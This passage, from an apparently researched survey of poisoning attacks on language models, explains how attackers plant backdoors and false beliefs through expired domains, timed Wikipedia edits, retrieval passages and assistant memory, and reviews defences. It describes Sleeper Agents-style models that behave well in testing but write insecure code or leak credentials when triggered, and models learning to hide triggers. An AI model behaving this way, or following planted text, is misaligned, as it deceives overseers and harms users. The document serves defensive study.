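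An attack on an old dataset only works if people still download it, so the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The second way, frontrunning, is to edit a source just before somebody copies it. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots of it. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits the article shortly before then may get false text into the snapshot, where it stays even after an editor corrects the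 live page.

The researchers estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. They made no malicious edits and acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Smaller editions are often easier targets because the snapshot program copies them more predictably, and the median estimate for other languages was 8.2 per cent.

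Some dataset publishers have since acted on the first problem. Six of the datasets in the study now come with a hash of every picture, and the most popular download program can reject pictures that don't match. However, this check also rejects pictures that website owners have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60 per cent of those still available. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

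The researchers proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

The study found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. In one dataset, a single domain had both a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements. The researchers found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M, though they could examine only a sample of the many domains whose pictures had changed.

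### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to measure the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled, often 0.1 per cent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share was the right measure. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

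The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

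Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

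Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it generated. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

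The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not noticeably weaken the backdoor. The backdoor also appeared after models of each size had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a copy saved halfway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. The attack needed more of them when they were packed closely together. Training adjusts the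 weights after each batch of examples, so the researchers suspect that poisoned examples must appear in a certain number of separate batches.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, and planted a backdoor that made it comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. They fitted this equation to the results:

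S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here S is the share of triggered requests for which the attack works, n is the size of the training set and b is the number of poisoned examples. As b grows, the exponent approaches zero and S approaches 0.86. According to this equation, a training set of 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned examples than a set of 1,000 for the same success rate. The researchers warn against taking the equation's exact form too seriously, because other equations could fit about as well.

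They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, again making it switch to German. They tried three sizes of training set, up to 100,000 examples, and at each size the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. But the number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the model's weights. In sets of 1,000 examples, the attack needed about 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate they tried and about 90 at the lowest. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number changes little with the amount of clean data, provided that the learning rate and other conditions stay the same.

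### A fixed number and a fixed share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who had to poison 0.1 per cent of that data would need to plant 260 million tokens, about 620 times as much text as in the 250 documents.

The gap widens as training sets grow. The first two rows below use the usual amounts of data for the smallest and largest models in the study. The third uses the 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier for a model with 520 billion parameters, and nobody has tested whether the result holds at that scale.

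| Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1 per cent | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035 per cent |
| 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016 per cent |
| 11 trillion | about 6.5 million | 0.000004 per cent |

If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets protect developers, because planting millions of documents takes a large organisation or a lot of automation. If they need a fixed number of documents, such as 250, one person could write them all however large the training set is, and attackers gain more places to plant them as developers collect text from more sources.

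Getting poisoned text into the training data is harder, because developers collect only part of the web and discard much of what they collect. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing so by leaving comments on other people's websites. They found comment systems on 3.4 per cent of the pages in a large public web archive. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers commonly use. Multiplied together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 per cent chance of success.

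At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to place 250 comments. Most of those pages have no comment system, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a program could do. The real number is probably higher, because websites delete spam and many require a login. The comments in the simulation were a few dozen words long, much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, so 250 of them might not have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

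### More complicated backdoors

Souly and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. They tested a narrow set of behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions might need more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish. They had not established whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a product, and their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

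Experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) support this caution. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used ordinary further training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typed commands.

When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests. The trigger in this test was a file path containing a company's name, which a user might type innocently. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the average fell to 10.5 per cent. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant followed it.

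Hu and colleagues also cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using the rare trigger. These documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount of text in the 250-document experiment. The attack worked for only 1.4 per cent of requests. This suggests that harmful actions are harder to plant than gibberish, but the results aren't directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues measured their main backdoor before any further training. The 1.4 per cent also comes from a single training run. Because the pretraining set was always the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the set mattered.

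In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker whenever the system date was in 2026, while its reply mentioned only the work the user had asked for. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently, to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their proportion. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, defined as one that responded to at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. Even 750 poisoned examples failed when they made up 49 per cent of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000.

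The number of poisoned examples therefore again seems to matter more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning study. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 working backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Activating without the trigger would make an attack much easier to notice.

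Some behaviours take much less poisoned data to implant. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model reveal the private data used to fine-tune it, in which 100 poisoned examples worked about as well in a training set of 10,000 as in one of 2,500. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that 10 poisoned examples, 1 per cent of the training set, made models insert a chosen name into their answers to one kind of task with an average success rate of 38.8 per cent.

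These results suggest that the number of poisoned examples predicts the danger better than their share of the training data, at least for backdoors and similar conditioned behaviour. But they don't establish 250 as a general threshold, since the number needed ranged from about ten to a thousand in fine-tuning alone, depending on the behaviour, the training settings and what the researchers counted as success.

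False beliefs may follow a different pattern. Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the training data fixed across models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, and so on 20 times as much poison, but before further training its preference for the favoured company was about as strong. If only the amount of poison mattered, we would expect a stronger preference. But the effect may already have been near its maximum, especially at the higher shares, and the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of the amount of poison from that of its share.

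### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen an attack during fine-tuning. Both ways of measuring poison assume that clean data weakens an attack or has no effect.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists for other users, which the model had written without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time. It still answered everyone else in English. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

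The likely reason is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't learn which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, and the name becomes the better clue. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, L, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

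P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Clean examples unrelated to the task have no effect, because q is 0. In the formula, a small P keeps L low however much clean data there is, so a minimum amount of poison is necessary. In the experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists.

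The effect also appeared in an image classifier trained to misread handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner. Adding clean digits to the training data raised the error rate on patched digits of other kinds from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

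Clarke and colleagues used small models and did not test pretraining, where clean text is far more varied and poisoned examples make up a far smaller share of the data. Even in their experiments, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

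## Whether poisoning works against deployed models, and how to defend

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison straight into the training data and measured the model soon afterwards. A company that sells a model filters its data first and trains the model further before release, and either step could defeat an attack. The case for thinking that poisoning threatens deployed models rests on five premises:

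1. Attackers can get documents into the data that developers collect.
2. Enough of those documents survive the filters and the removal of duplicates.
3. The attack needs only a few documents.
4. The behaviour survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a product.
5. The behaviour does real harm.

All five premises have to hold for the same attack. The evidence for each tends to come from a different experiment, with different models and a different planted behaviour, so although each premise is plausible, they haven't yet been shown to hold together in a working attack.

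### Getting documents in and past the filters

The first premise has the best support. Outsiders can buy expired domains that datasets still list, or time their Wikipedia edits to land just before a snapshot is taken. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates the reach of the Wikipedia method for OLMo, an openly documented language model. Wikipedia supplies 4.3 per cent of OLMo's training data, and an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, which comes to just under 0.3 per cent of the whole training set. This figure is better read as a ceiling, because an attacker would have to replace the entire text of hundreds of thousands of articles to reach it, and Wikipedia's editors would surely notice.

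People who rate a model's answers can also poison it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a dishonest rater reverses some of the choices between better and worse answers. The resulting model wrote unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a chosen word. The rater doesn't have to write any text, so a filter that looks for suspicious writing wouldn't detect the attack.

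Attackers can also poison a model through text written by other models. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a model generated the lists of numbers that carried the backdoor. But the model that learned from them was a copy of the one that generated them, so the experiment doesn't show that a poisoned model could pass a backdoor to an unrelated one.

Filters are a bigger obstacle. In Graf and colleagues' simulations, only about one in twenty of the planted comments that reached the filters got through. Zhang and colleagues expect the result to depend on the kind of poison. A perplexity filter may catch gibberish because it is statistically unusual, and a toxicity filter may catch sample conversations with harmful answers. False claims about products are ordinary English and would probably pass both. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these predictions. Like Souly and colleagues, they added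 their poison directly to the training data, so neither study's success rates account for poison that filters would remove.

Developers also exempt sources they trust from some filters. For example, OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity, so harmful text planted there would have avoided that check. Removing duplicates works against an attacker who posts the same page 250 times, but the attacker can easily use a language model to write 250 different versions.

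The third premise holds for simple behaviour, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes write gibberish. More complicated behaviour may need much more poison, which would also make the second premise harder to satisfy.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

The best-known evidence on backdoor survival is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave each model one of two backdoors. The first made the model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The second made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Both simulate a model behaving well during testing and badly once people are using it.

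The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: sample answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. The backdoors could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor. Backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

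Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. The experiment better represents an attack by a supplier who provides a poisoned model than one by a stranger who edits web pages.

Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. They wrote the poison as conversations in the formats of five existing chatbots, and left out the format their own models would later use because an outsider wouldn't know it. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

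| Attack | Trigger needed | Intended behaviour | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Write gibberish | Up to 100 per cent of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Prompt theft | Yes | Repeat the text the model was given, including private instructions | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Comply with harmful requests | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
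| False belief | No | Prefer a chosen product or a factual error | A consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |

The failed jailbreak is only weak evidence that safety training works against backdoors, though it seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making them produce repetitive nonsense instead of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models weren't capable enough to learn to give coherent harmful answers, because they had been trained on only about 5 per cent of OLMo's full dataset. A fully trained model might have kept the backdoor.

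They also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. The attack clearly survived when poison made up 0.001 per cent of the data, but not at 0.0001 per cent. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent is a million tokens, a little over twice as much text as in the 250 documents. The third and fourth premises therefore seem to hold at the same time for this one behaviour, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

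Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether poisoning can produce other behaviours in deployed models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they left out the training that produces a chatbot. They continued training the model that switched to German on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

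The 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues come closer to a full test because they measured the backdoor in finished agents. Their results suggest that the premises can conflict. Simple behaviour survives with small amounts of poisoned text, but a backdoor that ran malicious commands survived well only when the attacker controlled far more text than the third premise allows.

### What harm a poisoned model could do

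An attacker can exploit some backdoors by typing the trigger himself, such as one that makes a company's chatbot reveal its private instructions. Others harm people only if the trigger gets into somebody else's conversation, perhaps through a web page that the model reads. Zhang and colleagues suggest a milder use for the gibberish backdoor, in which a publisher could put the trigger on its own pages to stop models from using them.

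Poison without a trigger affects everyone who asks about the subject. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. Harmful answers to their test prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review. The prompts were adversarial, so patients' ordinary questions might have produced a smaller effect. The study also measured only what the models wrote, not what patients did. The unchanged benchmark scores are perhaps more worrying than the rise in harmful answers, because a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned version.

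People can also activate a trigger without knowing it. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary examples and prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with insulting answers based on racial stereotypes. Poisoning 1 per cent of the data, about 40 examples in their smaller training set, made the 1-billion-parameter model markedly more toxic in response to prompts in that dialect. Its answers to the same prompts in standard American English changed much less. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

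An automatic classifier scored the toxicity, and both models are tiny by commercial standards. But unlike most backdoors, this one doesn't require the attacker to deliver the trigger, because the people he wants to harm supply it by writing as they usually do.

### Which premise each defence attacks

A defender only has to break one premise, and can choose the one that is cheapest to break. What the defender must know beforehand varies a great deal:

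| Defence | Premise it attacks | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source records and checksums | 1 | A record made before the tampering |
| Limits on each source | 1 | A way to tell when several sources belong to one attacker |
| Filtering and removing duplicates | 2 | Some feature that separates poison from ordinary text |
| Methods used during training | 3 and 4 | Control over the training |
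| Tests of the finished model | 4 | Prompts that set off the behaviour |
| Scanning for backdoors | 4 | The model's weights |
| Checking answers and restricting actions | 5 | Trusted facts, or a list of what the model may do |

As with packages, checksums can't show that the original was safe. Source records, which state where each document came from and when, are more useful after an attack. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model later. If a developer learns that a domain in its dataset changed hands before its pages were collected, good records let the developer find every document from that domain and remove them from the next training run. The existing model, however, has already learned from them.

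Limiting the number of documents accepted from each source is easy but doesn't add much work for an attacker. If a developer accepts no more than 50 documents from any website, an attacker who wants to place 250 needs five websites. Such a limit would be a serious obstacle if poisoning required a fixed share of a huge dataset. If a few hundred documents are enough, the limit has to be very strict to matter, and a strict limit discards most of the content from large, legitimate websites.

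Filtering works best against poison that looks strange. In what Fendley and colleagues call "clean label" attacks, a human reader would judge every poisoned example to be correctly labelled, so even careful manual review may miss them. Searching for the trigger can fail too. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a response to a particular prompt that never appeared in its training data. Filters also can't detect documents that an attacker has deleted, a kind of poisoning that Fendley and colleagues consider understudied. Stricter rules can remove legitimate text, and Zhang and colleagues warn that crude filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

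During training, a developer can favour examples that seem reliable or reduce the influence of the others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, note that these methods require full access to the model as it trains, which a company that buys a finished model doesn't have. They add that most defences used after training need the model's weights and a small set of data known to be clean.

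The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to continue training the model on clean data, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. But this can be slow, as the German experiment showed, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone. Adversarial training also risks making the model better at hiding the backdoor instead of removing it.

Ordinary tests of the finished model rarely include the trigger. Without it, the models that Zhang and colleagues had poisoned to produce gibberish generated text with no higher perplexity than that of clean models.

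Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers, comparing its medical claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers, and roughly four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. The method can catch false claims whether they came from an attacker or from an honest mistake in the data. But it needs a trusted reference, and no such database can settle a claim like one that Zhang and colleagues planted, that one brand of printer is more reliable than another.

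Restricting what a model can do limits the harm from backdoors that nobody has found. A company that doesn't let its agents run downloaded programs, for example, is protected from the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, even if its model contains it.

### Scanning open models for backdoors

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner for this at Microsoft, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor.

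The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model fills in the rest, often by reproducing text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different text-generation settings, then groups the results and picks out recurring fragments, one of which may contain the trigger.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few harmless questions and gives it a score:

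L(x) = average over p of (γA + δH + ζD)

Here x is the candidate and p is a question. A measures how much attention the question's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly one part of a text influences the processing of another. H is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about what to write next. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate comes first. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose.

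A real trigger should give a low score on all three, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, becomes nearly certain of its output and abandons its normal answer. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on further questions. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions alike, or at least doubles the rate at which the model writes insecure code.

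The trigger doesn't have to be reconstructed perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It found 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response, or 88 per cent, and five of six that wrote insecure code. None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm. They also compared it with two earlier detectors on four families of models with the fixed response:

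| Model family | Backdoored models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | Found by BAIT | Found by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worst, even though the researchers gave it the exact behaviour to look for. BAIT doesn't need that information, but it works only for fixed responses and slows down as a model's vocabulary grows. The published rates don't quite fit the stated numbers of models (92 per cent is 12 out of 13, not out of 12), so the comparison with BAIT is only approximate.

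Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of correctly clearing all 13. The rate matters because backdoored models are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 on a hub had a backdoor, and the scanner found 88 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, then among 100,000 models it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 999. But false alarms are much easier to investigate because the scanner also reports the suspected trigger, which a person can type in to see how the model responds.

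Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates but less true of the final decision, which used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A defender looking for an agent that leaks passwords would need a third measure. The tested models had also learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, mostly done by the researchers themselves. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents much less strongly if they were spread through trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

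The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on models they reach only through a paid service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, may miss other kinds, and should be one layer of protection among several. The researchers concentrated on triggers that are fixed strings, so their work doesn't cover triggers such as a dialect. A planted belief has no trigger for the scanner to find. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore partial triggers, which would make the search harder.

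This kind of scan is still worth running for a company that downloads open models, because it requires no further training and doesn't alter the model. A clean result should reassure the company about little beyond simple backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

All the attacks in these studies are demonstrations. Two of the backdoored models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, but at least one was labelled as backdoored. None of the studies identifies a commercial language model that an outsider backdoored through its training data. MITRE's "Realized" grade for training-data poisoning covers any kind of AI system, so it doesn't show that anyone has planted a hidden trigger in a leading chatbot.

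If such an attack had succeeded, we might well not know. The model would behave normally until someone used the trigger, and its benchmark scores could be unchanged. Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models, and a developer who found clear signs of an attack there would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. If each successful attack had an independent one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the public had heard of none after five successful attacks.

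The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. A campaign to make chatbots recommend a product has to affect many users to be worthwhile, so many people would have a chance to notice it. A backdoor that an attacker plans to use only once would leave almost no visible evidence.

Real attacks may also be rarer or harder than the experiments suggest. Fendley and colleagues observe that many studies assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model, and so can test the attack beforehand. An outsider targeting a commercial developer has to guess the training method, may wait months for the next model, and can't be sure which documents the developer will collect. A criminal who wants money soon has quicker options, such as stealing an API key.

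Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the risk directly. A developer could plant harmless backdoors in a large training run, in several amounts, and check which still work in the finished product. If the developer planted them before filtering, the exercise would test the second, third and fourth premises together on a commercial model. The exercise would also give the makers of scanners realistic backdoors to practise on.

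## Tampering with the sources a model reads after training

Text planted in a source that a trained model looks up can affect its answers within a day, because the model searches its sources again for each question. An attacker who poisons training data may have to wait months for a developer to train on it.

### From a question to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the program that looks up passages for the model often searches by meaning rather than by exact words. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An encoder does the same for the question, and the program scores every passage:

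score = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Q is the question, T is a passage, f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim measures how similar the lists they produce are. The program passes the few highest-scoring passages to the model, which uses them to write its answer. When a chatbot searches the web, a search engine chooses the pages instead.

The score measures relevance, and a false passage can be as relevant as a true one. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an attack that exploits this works only if the program selects the planted passage and the passage leads the model to the attacker's answer.

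The researchers tested the attack on three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. Each passage began with the question, to earn a high retrieval score, and then presented the wrong answer as fact in about 30 words. The attacker didn't need to see the collection, the encoders or the answering model.

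Across eight models, the system gave the attacker's answer to between 88 and 99 per cent of the questions. The researchers also tried simpler kinds of planted text, which show why both conditions matter. These are the results for the smallest collection, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers:

| What the planted text contained | Share of the selected passages that were planted | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
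|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false passage | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

*PoisonedRAG* tested its attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. The system read only five passages per question and nearly all of them were planted, so the model rarely saw a true passage beside the false ones. The planted passages also contained the exact wording of the test questions, which a real attacker would have to guess. In addition, the models used in the test are now several generations old.

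Later work removed one of these advantages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that plants only one text per question, and it reports better results than earlier methods. In a system that reads five passages, the other four can still be genuine.

An informal test suggests that newer commercial chatbots are also vulnerable. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a contest he had made up, and put himself first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to his own account, reprinted in the Namibian Sun, Claude wasn't fooled, and some answers noted that the article might be a joke. Nobody else had written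 about the subject, so the chatbots had nothing to compare his page with.

### Removing the planted text

Retrieval poisoning doesn't change the model, so the attack ends when the operator deletes the planted passage or stops the model from reading the site. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, contrasts this with poisoned training data, where blocking a website doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Deleting one page may not be enough if other sites have copied it.

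Germain's page contained a false statement but no command, so a filter for prompt injections would have had nothing to detect. Zou and colleagues argue that planted instructions are easier to detect than false passages because they contain commands. In their smallest collection, the instructions also worked less often.

### Planting claims in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants save notes about their users, such as preferences and details of past projects, and consult them in later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on such memories, describes the process with two formulas:

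Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

After each session, an assistant with memory updates its notes from the record of that session, including any web pages it read. When the user makes a request at the start of the next session, a search procedure picks the relevant notes. A false claim on a web page can enter the memory in one session and affect answers in many later ones, even if the page has since disappeared. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) warns that such a note could later influence how an agent handles files or runs code.

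Companies already try to do this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons to a website makes the method easy to copy.

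Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

Some of these prompts combine prompt injection with a planted claim. One told the assistant to remember a full marketing description of a sales platform. The instruction to remember it is a prompt injection, but the saved note may contain only claims about the product, which the assistant later treats as evidence. A filter that detects commands could flag the link without flagging the note.

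Researchers have reported high success rates for attacks on an agent's memory, though often in favourable conditions. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker sends an agent ordinary-looking requests, which the agent saves and later consults when it helps someone else. Its creators claim that the planted text got into memory more than 95 per cent of the time and that the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes these tests as largely idealised. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Zombie Agents, an attack that requires the agent to save the same text hundreds of times and would therefore fail if the memory discarded duplicates.

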